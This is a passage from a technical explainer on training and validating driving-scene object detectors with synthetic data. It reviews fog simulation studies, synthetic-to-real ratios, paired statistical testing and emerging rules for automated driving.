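| Fog, mixed | 30.8 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 5.9 |

Training on simulated fog added 5 to 6 points in simulated fog but slightly lowered the score in real fog. Mohamed and Huang suspect that errors in the estimated distances caused the drop. But the detector trained on clear images also scored only 6.5, so fog is probably not the main difficulty. The real images came from Bijelic and colleagues' recordings in northern Europe, which used a different camera and different labels. A detector trained on about 800 of those images scored 25.5 on held-out images from the same dataset.

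The paper also reports that 75% of the mixed-fog images train a detector as well as all of the 150 m fog images. This holds on clear images, where the smaller set scored 29.8 against 29.3, and roughly on mixed fog (30.3 against 30.5). On 150 m fog, the smaller set scored 31.1 against 31.9, a gap well above the variation between runs. Needing fewer images is also a benefit only in simulated tests, since neither set helped in real fog.

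#### Fine-tuning on real fog

Next, Mohamed and Huang fine-tuned the fog-trained detectors on real fog. They split 1,140 images by scene, using about 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. The test set therefore has about 170 images and, if the objects are evenly spread, about 500 labelled objects. They also tested Multifog KITTI, a rival set of simulated fog images.

| Earlier training | Rate 0.0002 | Rate 0.002 | Rate 0.02 (default) | Rate 0.2 |
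|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated fog | not reported | not reported | 25.5 | not reported |
| Waymo, 150 m fog | 15.7 | 21.6 | 24.5 | 25.7 |
| Waymo, mixed fog | 15.3 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| Multifog KITTI | 15.5 | 20.1 | 23.6 | 26.7 |

At the default rate, training first on any of the three sets of simulated fog lowered the final score. This is negative transfer, in which earlier training on one kind of data reduces final accuracy on another. At ten times the default rate, all three detectors scored higher than the one trained only on real data.

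The newest version of the paper reports a gain of up to 1.17 points, but this was with Multifog KITTI. The gains with Clear2Fog's own Waymo sets were 0.14 and 0.57 points, within the variation between runs. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 1.67 points, which matches a separate test in which Clear2Fog added mixed fog to KITTI and the detector scored 27.2.

Mohamed and Huang report results for the real-only detector only at the default rate, but for the other detectors at four rates, so only the others could benefit from tuning. The other detectors' scores rose with every increase up to the highest rate tested. With only about 800 training images, lower rates may have left them too little time to adapt. The real-only detector may have had the same problem, in which case a higher rate would raise its score too and could remove the gain. Mohamed and Huang also compared the rates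 on the test set instead of the validation set, which favours whichever rate happened to suit those 170 images.

The earlier finding that the two fog simulators train detectors about equally well comes from this same KITTI test. Detectors trained on Multifog KITTI's fog scored 27.9 and those trained on Clear2Fog's mixed fog scored 27.2, and each score varied by more than a point between runs. Both scored higher than detectors trained on the Waymo sets, even though the KITTI sets are about 36 times smaller. KITTI was recorded in Germany, so its streets may be more like those in the real fog images, but the paper doesn't state the learning rate for this test, which could also have affected the scores.

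### What ratio studies found

Many studies look for the best ratio of synthetic to real images. In *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026) built three datasets, each with 4,200 real images and either 0, 2,100 or 4,200 images from a game engine, and kept 30% of each for validation. They tested 13 detectors on 517 real images of village roads, with objects such as electric tricycles and market stalls.

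| Synthetic images per real image | Best single detector (YOLO11m) | Mean of all 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| 0.5 | 75.8 | 69.5 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 66.9 |

The paper recommends using half as many synthetic images as real ones, but at that ratio five of the 13 detectors improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. On average, the detectors did best with no synthetic images. The team trained the real-only versions on a different computer, apparently with a different batch size, which makes small differences unreliable.

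Other studies found very different ratios of real to synthetic data. *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications* (2025) trained a pressure gauge detector. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026) tried 30 ratios for a model that counts canola branches. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*, Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) had only 86 real training photographs. In *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, Smutny and Jones (2025) used two networks to classify cats, dogs and welds.

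| Task | Best number of synthetic images per real one | Effect of adding more |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure gauges | 1 (96.2, against 93.6 for real only) | 3 per real image gave 92.8 |
| Canola branches | 7 (8% less error than real only) | Little change up to 18, worse than real only beyond 22 |
| Waste | 0 (69.1) | All 695 added images gave 48.7 |
| Cats, dogs and welds | 0.01 to 0.83, depending on task and network | No consistent change |

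The gauge paper reports in its text that training on three synthetic images per real one still beat training on real data alone, but its results table contradicts this. The waste result is severe partly because the 695 images showed only about 100 objects, and the test set had only 31 photographs.

#### Replacing real images

The experiments above added synthetic images to a fixed real set. In *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) instead kept the total at 10,756 drone images and replaced real ones with rendered ones. No mixture beat training on real images alone, which gave scores of 73.1 for the detector RF-DETR and 71.4 for YOLOv11. Replacing half of the real images lowered RF-DETR's score only to 71.4. Replacing 70% lowered RF-DETR's score by 3.3 points and YOLOv11's by 7.2. When all the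 images were rendered, RF-DETR scored 36.5 and YOLOv11 scored 23.0.

The researchers conclude that synthetic images can replace up to half of the real ones, but they did not train a detector on half of the real images alone. If such a detector also scored about 71, the synthetic images would have contributed nothing, and half of the real images would have been redundant.

When the researchers instead added all their synthetic images to the full real set, YOLOv11's score rose to 76.3 and RF-DETR's fell to 69.8. The combined set was four times as large as the real set, and YOLOv11 trained for the same number of epochs, so longer training may explain part of its gain.

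### Why no ratio carries over

A simplified calculation shows how the best mixture depends on the data. Suppose a team wants to estimate the average height of a city's pedestrians. It has n real measurements with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and a simulator that can produce unlimited pedestrians whose average height is wrong by b cm. If the simulator gets a weight of w and the real measurements 1 − w, the expected squared error is

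(1 − w)² × 100/n + w² × b².

This is smallest when

w = (100/n) / (100/n + b²).

| Real measurements | Simulator's error | Best weight for the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 cm | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 cm | 9% |
| 100 | 0.5 cm | 80% |
| 100 | 3 cm | 10% |

Training a detector is far more complicated, but it involves the same trade-off between too few real examples and a generator's consistent errors. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025), adding synthetic images helped most when the detector was trained on only 10% of the real data.

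In the landmine study, the effect of synthetic images depended heavily on how they were generated. Replacing 30% of the real images with the original renderings lowered performance by 1 to 3 points, but the drop was 17 to 19 points when a neural network meant to make the renderings look more real had processed them first. The tolerable share of synthetic images also depended on the sensor. In tests on blends of visible and thermal images, replacing 70% of the real images with renderings lowered performance by 2 points when the blend was mostly visible and by 7 when it was mostly thermal, probably because the simulation of heat was crude.

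Targeting can also shift the best ratio. Darvishpour and colleagues found that when the plant simulator determined how often each branch count appeared, using more than 22 synthetic images per real one did harm. When they matched the branch counts to a smoothed version of the real distribution, 45 synthetic images per real one gave the lowest error in the study. With equal numbers of synthetic images for every branch count, the same ratio made the error 59% higher than with real data alone. They calculated the real distribution partly from test images, which may make the matched version look slightly better than it is, but hardly enough to explain so large a difference.

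The best ratio also depends on the kind of images the model must handle. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, partly realistic images mainly improved results on photographs similar to the real training set, while randomised images mainly improved results on unfamiliar photographs. A ratio chosen by testing on photographs similar to the training set could therefore be wrong for a team that wants robustness.

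### Choosing a share with a small sweep

Since published ratios are unreliable guides, developers need to test a few on their own data:

1. Set aside real validation images of both the hard condition and ordinary scenes, separate from the final test set.
2. Train with synthetic images filling 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of each batch. Use the same number of steps each time and repeat each run with three random seeds, which makes 12 runs.
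3. Try the best share with a final stage on real images only, at two or three learning rates. Give the real-only model the same choice of rates and the same total number of steps.
4. Choose the smallest synthetic share whose score is within the noise of the best, provided that ordinary scenes don't suffer.
5. Score the chosen model once on the test set.

The validation images must be real. Zhu et al. and the landmine researchers split their mixed sets at random, so their validation images included synthetic ones. The landmine study also used its validation images to choose which version of each detector to keep, and this may favour versions that do well on synthetic images. Researchers can also use real validation images to decide when to end a first stage of training on synthetic images. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) stops that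 stage when the score on real images no longer improves.

For the invented detector, a sweep might give these average recall figures:

| Synthetic share per batch | Night, more than half hidden | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 92.0% |
| 25% | 58% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 91.4% |
| 75% | 57% | 90.1% |

The difference between 58% and 60% could easily be due to chance, because the validation set has 370 hidden pedestrians. The developers should choose 25%, which leaves daytime recall almost unchanged.

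### Losses on ordinary scenes

A small loss in common conditions can outweigh a large gain in rare ones. The invented detector's original test set has 5,000 daytime pedestrians and 40 who are more than half hidden at night. If the synthetic share rose from 25% to 50%, the detector would find about one more of the hidden pedestrians and miss 25 more of the daytime ones. The developers may still accept this if the additional pedestrians missed by day are far away and in no danger, but they need to look at those misses first.

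In Clear2Fog's large-scale tests, training Faster R-CNN on mixed fog instead of clear images lowered its score on clear scenes by 2.7 points and raised its score in mixed simulated fog by 6.3. If the two scores are weighted by how much driving happens in each condition, fog would have to make up about 30% of driving for the gain to offset the loss. Bijelic and colleagues put thick fog at about 0.01% of typical driving in North America. Average precision for pedestrians in clear weather fell from 34.9 to 32.4 after training on mixed fog, and to 30.0 after training on 150 m fog. A second detector, YOLOX-S, lost about 2.3 points in clear weather with either kind of fog.

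Those detectors trained on no clear Waymo images, so keeping some in every batch should avoid much of the loss. In the CARLA study that blended rendered and generated images, adding the full synthetic mix to clear-weather data improved clear-weather segmentation. The smaller loss with mixed fog suggests that varying the strength of the alteration also helps. If training ends with a stage on real images of the hard condition, that stage should also include ordinary real images, because accuracy on them can fall then too.

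Another option is to keep separate models and switch between them. Li and colleagues describe an earlier landmine-detection system with 33 small detectors and a light sensor that selects one as the light changes. This protects daytime accuracy because the daytime model never trains on night images. In a car, the switch would have to work at dusk and in tunnels, and a wrong choice would leave the car using the weaker model.

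## Testing whether robustness has improved

The developers of the hypothetical detector chose a mixture of real and synthetic data that did well on their validation images, so its score on those images is probably a little too high. To find out whether the repair works, they need to test the detector on real scenes they didn't use in developing it.

### The test in order

1. Before the repair begins, set aside real scenes of the target condition, similar scenes with nobody in them, and a set of ordinary scenes.
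2. Separate these from the training and validation data by place and by recording, not by frame.
3. Train three detectors: one on real images only, one on real images with simple alterations such as pasted obstacles, and one on real and synthetic images. Give each the same number of training steps and the same number of attempts at tuning.
4. Repeat each run with several random seeds, which change the starting parameters and the order of the images.
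5. Run all the detectors on the same reserved scenes and compare them pedestrian by pedestrian.

The first step avoids the problem with DriveDreamer-RSI, whose final scores came from the same scenes that had guided the generation. The third keeps developers from crediting synthetic images with the effect of longer training, which accounted for most of Dream4Drive's apparent gain. The detector trained with simple alterations, such as pasted vans, shows whether the developers need a generator or could do just as well without one.

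### A paired comparison

The reserved set contains 370 pedestrians at night who are more than half hidden, each from a separate encounter. The old model is the detector trained only on real images, and the new model was trained on both real and synthetic images.

| | New model finds | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model finds | 170 | 22 |
| Old model misses | 52 | 126 |

The old model finds 192 of the 370 people (52%) and the new one 222 (60%), a net gain of 30 people or 8.1 points. Both models were tested on the same people, and 296 gave the same result with both, so only the 74 whom one model found and the other missed can show which model is better. The 95% intervals calculated separately for the two recalls (47 to 57% and 55 to 65%) ignore this pairing, so their overlap does not mean that the gain is due to chance.

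McNemar's test uses just those 74. If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the new model would win about 37 of them, give or take 4.3. It won 52. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is about 0.0006. A common shortcut, with b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (52 − 22)² / 74 = 12.2,

where anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

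The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. With n pedestrians, its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

or 4.5 points here, so the true gain is probably between 3.6 and 12.6 points.

#### Repeating the training

McNemar's test compares two trained models, not two ways of training. With another seed, the same training method might have gained 3 points or 12. Suppose five pairs of runs give gains of 8, 5, 9, 3 and 7 points. The mean is 6.4, and the 95% interval based on the spread between runs is 3.4 to 9.4. The developers should report this mean instead of the best run. But all five pairs are tested on the same 370 people, so the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from which people were sampled.

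When synthetic and real data differ, a model's performance on real data can depend heavily on chance in training. In a simplified experiment, Odunlami and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic points and moved those points step by step away from the real ones. At one distance, the best runs still had about the lowest possible error on real points, while the worst did no better than guessing. How well a classifier had learned the synthetic points did not predict whether it would do well or badly on the real ones.

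#### False alarms and daytime recall

A lower confidence threshold raises recall by itself, so the developers should first use validation images to set thresholds that give both models the same false alarm rate.

Even then, the new model may have learned to report a person at every parked van. Suppose the developers run both models on 1,000 reserved frames of vans with nobody behind them. The new model alone raises a false alarm in 19 frames, and the old model alone in 5. The same test gives a probability of about 0.007, so the new model is almost certainly worse here. The developers could raise its threshold, again using validation images, but they would lose some of the 8 points.

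Developers need to decide before testing how large a loss in daytime recall they will accept. Suppose that, of 5,000 daytime pedestrians, the new model detects 65 whom the old one missed and misses 70 whom the old one detected. The net loss is 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.5. The new model passes if the limit was 1 point, but a limit of 0.5 points would require more data, because the true loss could be 0.6. Finding no significant loss isn't enough, since a test on 50 pedestrians would hardly ever show one.

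### When a synthetic test can stand in for a real one

A synthetic test set is cheap and gives exact control over conditions, so it would be very useful if it ranked models in the same order as real scenes do. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using segmentation models trained on clear Cityscapes images. They scored each model on 15 simulated corruptions of medium strength and on the real bad-weather and night images in ACDC, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores.

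| Simulated test | Real test | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The researchers' conclusion from the first row, that nobody needs to photograph difficult conditions, is much too strong. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is 12% for fog and 7% for night. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so the name of a corruption is a poor guide to what it measures. Part of the 0.76 may reflect general quality, since a better model tends to score higher on everything.

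The correlations were measured only on models that had not trained on the corruptions. Repaired detectors often have trained on them, which biases the simulated test in their favour, so the correlations may not hold for these detectors.

#### S2R-Bench

Wang and colleagues built S2R-Bench to compare simulated and real sensor disturbances. They trained detectors on clear recordings, then tested them on recordings with real snow, fog, strong light and other disturbances, and on clear recordings to which existing software had added the same disturbances. The scores below are average precision for locating cars in 3D.

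The researchers call a simulation good if a detector's score on it is within 30% of its score in the real condition. One simulator met this standard for a camera detector in light snow, with a score of 23.1 against 25.2 in real snow. The detector's scores in simulated fog were much too high, at between 22.7 and 30.6 with three simulators against 7.9 in real fog. A fourth simulator gave 38.8 in every condition, presumably because it left the camera images unchanged. Real fog was the hardest of the six disturbances for this detector, but none of the first three simulators made fog the hardest.

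The paper doesn't calculate whether simulated and real data rank models in the same order, but its results allow a small check with two detectors. PointPillars uses only lidar in this comparison, while Focals Conv combines lidar with camera images. Focals Conv scored slightly higher in real moderate snow and strong light, and 27 points higher when the sensors were misaligned. It also scored higher in these three conditions in all three simulators that alter lidar data. In real light snow, PointPillars scored 54.1 and Focals Conv 44.2, yet Focals Conv led by 0.1 to 2.5 points in all three simulators. In real tunnels, PointPillars scored 67.4 and Focals Conv an oddly low 1.8, but PointPillars led in only one simulator. In real fog, the two detectors have identical scores to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. All three simulators ranked the detectors correctly in three of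 the five conditions where the real scores differed, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence either way.

S2R-Bench also shows what can happen when developers judge a repair by simulation. Wang and colleagues trained the camera detector again, this time on real disturbed recordings:

| Test | Trained on clear recordings | Trained on real disturbed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Real fog | 7.9 | 21.5 |
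| Simulated fog, three simulators | 22.7 to 30.6 | 18.9 to 20.0 |
| Real moderate snow | 9.1 | 22.0 |
| Simulated moderate snow, three simulators | 15.4 to 22.4 | 14.2 to 16.5 |

Training on real disturbances more than doubled both scores on real tests but lowered the score with every one of these simulators. A team with only simulated tests would have rejected a method that worked. However, because the simulated tests start from clear drives, they favour the detector trained on clear drives from the same collection. They also use different scenes from the real tests, so some of the gap between the real and simulated scores may have nothing to do with fog or snow.

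Developers can use a synthetic test set for early comparisons if they have checked it against real images of the same condition, as Pais and colleagues did for low light, and if no model being tested was trained on images from the same simulator. They can also use it to find the fog density at which a single detector begins to fail. They should use results on real scenes to decide whether to accept a repair.

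### The circular problem of validation data

That advice runs into a difficulty which Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, set out formally. Augmentation succeeds if

error on the target condition with augmentation < error without it.

Estimating either side requires labelled examples that represent the target condition, but developers usually turn to synthetic data because such examples are scarce.

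In the paper's example, a hospital adds generated cases to a small dataset for a clinical prediction model, and cross-validation on its own patients shows an improvement. At another hospital with different patients, the improvement may disappear or reverse, and the first hospital has no data that could reveal this. Similarly, a driving team that adds synthetic night scenes but tests on daytime streets can't tell whether its model has improved at night.

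Kulynych and colleagues also describe a success by another team, which used a diffusion model to generate medical images of under-represented groups. The resulting classifiers worked better at new clinics. The generator had trained on outside images, including unlabelled ones from the setting where the classifier would be used, so the images it produced could add relevant information. Still, a hospital copying the method would need labelled images of its own patients to know whether it had worked there.

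Testing takes fewer examples than training, typically hundreds rather than thousands, according to Kulynych and colleagues. They consider augmentation viable in the common situation where there is enough representative data for testing but not for training. Without any such data for testing, they argue, nobody can reliably tell whether augmentation helps or harms.

### Where scarce real cases do most good

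In the pilot for the invented detector, each doubling of the real training examples appeared to add about 4 points of recall. If the training set already has 1,000 real encounters, adding the 370 reserved ones would raise recall by about 2 points. If the developers keep those 370 for testing instead, they can recognise an 8-point gain and reject a repair that does harm. In the studies above, changing the share of synthetic images or the learning rate has moved scores by far more than 2 points, so being able to choose the right training recipe usually helps more than the extra training data.

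This argument is weaker when the training set is tiny. If it has only 160 real encounters, adding 370 more would raise recall by about 7 points, nearly as much as the synthetic images did. In that case, the team can use cross-validation. It divides all its real cases into five groups by place, trains five detectors with a different group left out each time, and tests each detector on the group it didn't train on, so every case is used for both training and testing. This takes five times the computing, and because the final detector trains on all the cases, none are left to test it on.

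Developers can detect smaller gains with more test cases. If the two models disagree on 20% of pedestrians, as in the example, the margin of error on the gain is about 9 percentage points with 100 cases, 5 with 370 and 2 with 1,500, so a team with 100 cases can confirm only a large improvement.

Adding synthetic cases to the test set doesn't solve this. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026) warn in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* that treating synthetic data as real observations can bias results and make them look more certain than they are. Suppose the new model finds 60% of the 370 real pedestrians and 75% of 3,700 synthetic ones. Pooling them gives a recall of 74% with a margin of about 1.4 points, which overstates the model's recall on real pedestrians despite the small margin.

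### Misleading signs of success

Realistic synthetic images are easy to overrate as a sign of improved robustness. Viewers strongly preferred Clear2Fog's images to an older simulator's, but detectors trained on either set performed about equally well. Image-quality scores such as the Fréchet inception distance were not a much better guide to detector performance. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, adjusted its simulated rain and snow until selected measures of appearance fell within the range of real weather photographs. The paper states that this does not check whether robustness rankings carry over to natural weather.

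A detector that improves only on simulated corruption may have learned patterns specific to the simulator. Clear2Fog's gains in simulated fog, for example, did not carry over to real fog.

An average can also rise while performance in the target condition gets worse. Suppose that, after a repair, the invented detector finds 50 more of the 5,000 daytime pedestrians in its original test set but 6 fewer of the 40 who are more than half hidden at night. Overall recall rises from 90.8% to 91.6%, while recall for those 40 falls from 40% to 25%.

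### What the rules for automated driving require

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early December. In its official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

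The new rules let manufacturers choose much of their evidence. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft it reviewed sets no single performance threshold. A manufacturer that relies on a repaired detector would therefore have to argue that its tests cover the conditions its cars will meet.

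Simulation can be part of the evidence, but its credibility also needs checking. The EU's approval rules for automated driving, on EUR-Lex, include criteria for assessing manufacturers' validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. They also specify which data manufacturers must report from cars in use. The UN rules for driver assistance, also on EUR-Lex, include an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains as well as specifications for physical tests. The S2R-Bench results for fog illustrate why a simulator needs to be checked separately for each condition.

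Details are still under discussion. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provisions for assessing them (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The car and parts industries' contribution to the UN's work on AI names data specification and management as one of five stages at which risks arise (listed by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. Possible topics include safety cases and advanced testing methods.

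Retraining may be the hardest issue for teams that repair a model repeatedly. Under a UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained model in a regulated safety system counts as a new version that needs to be validated, verified and assessed again. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's processes instead, including data management and change control, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Under either approach, a team that retrains every month needs a supply of new reserved scenes, because a test set becomes less independent each time its results influence the next version.
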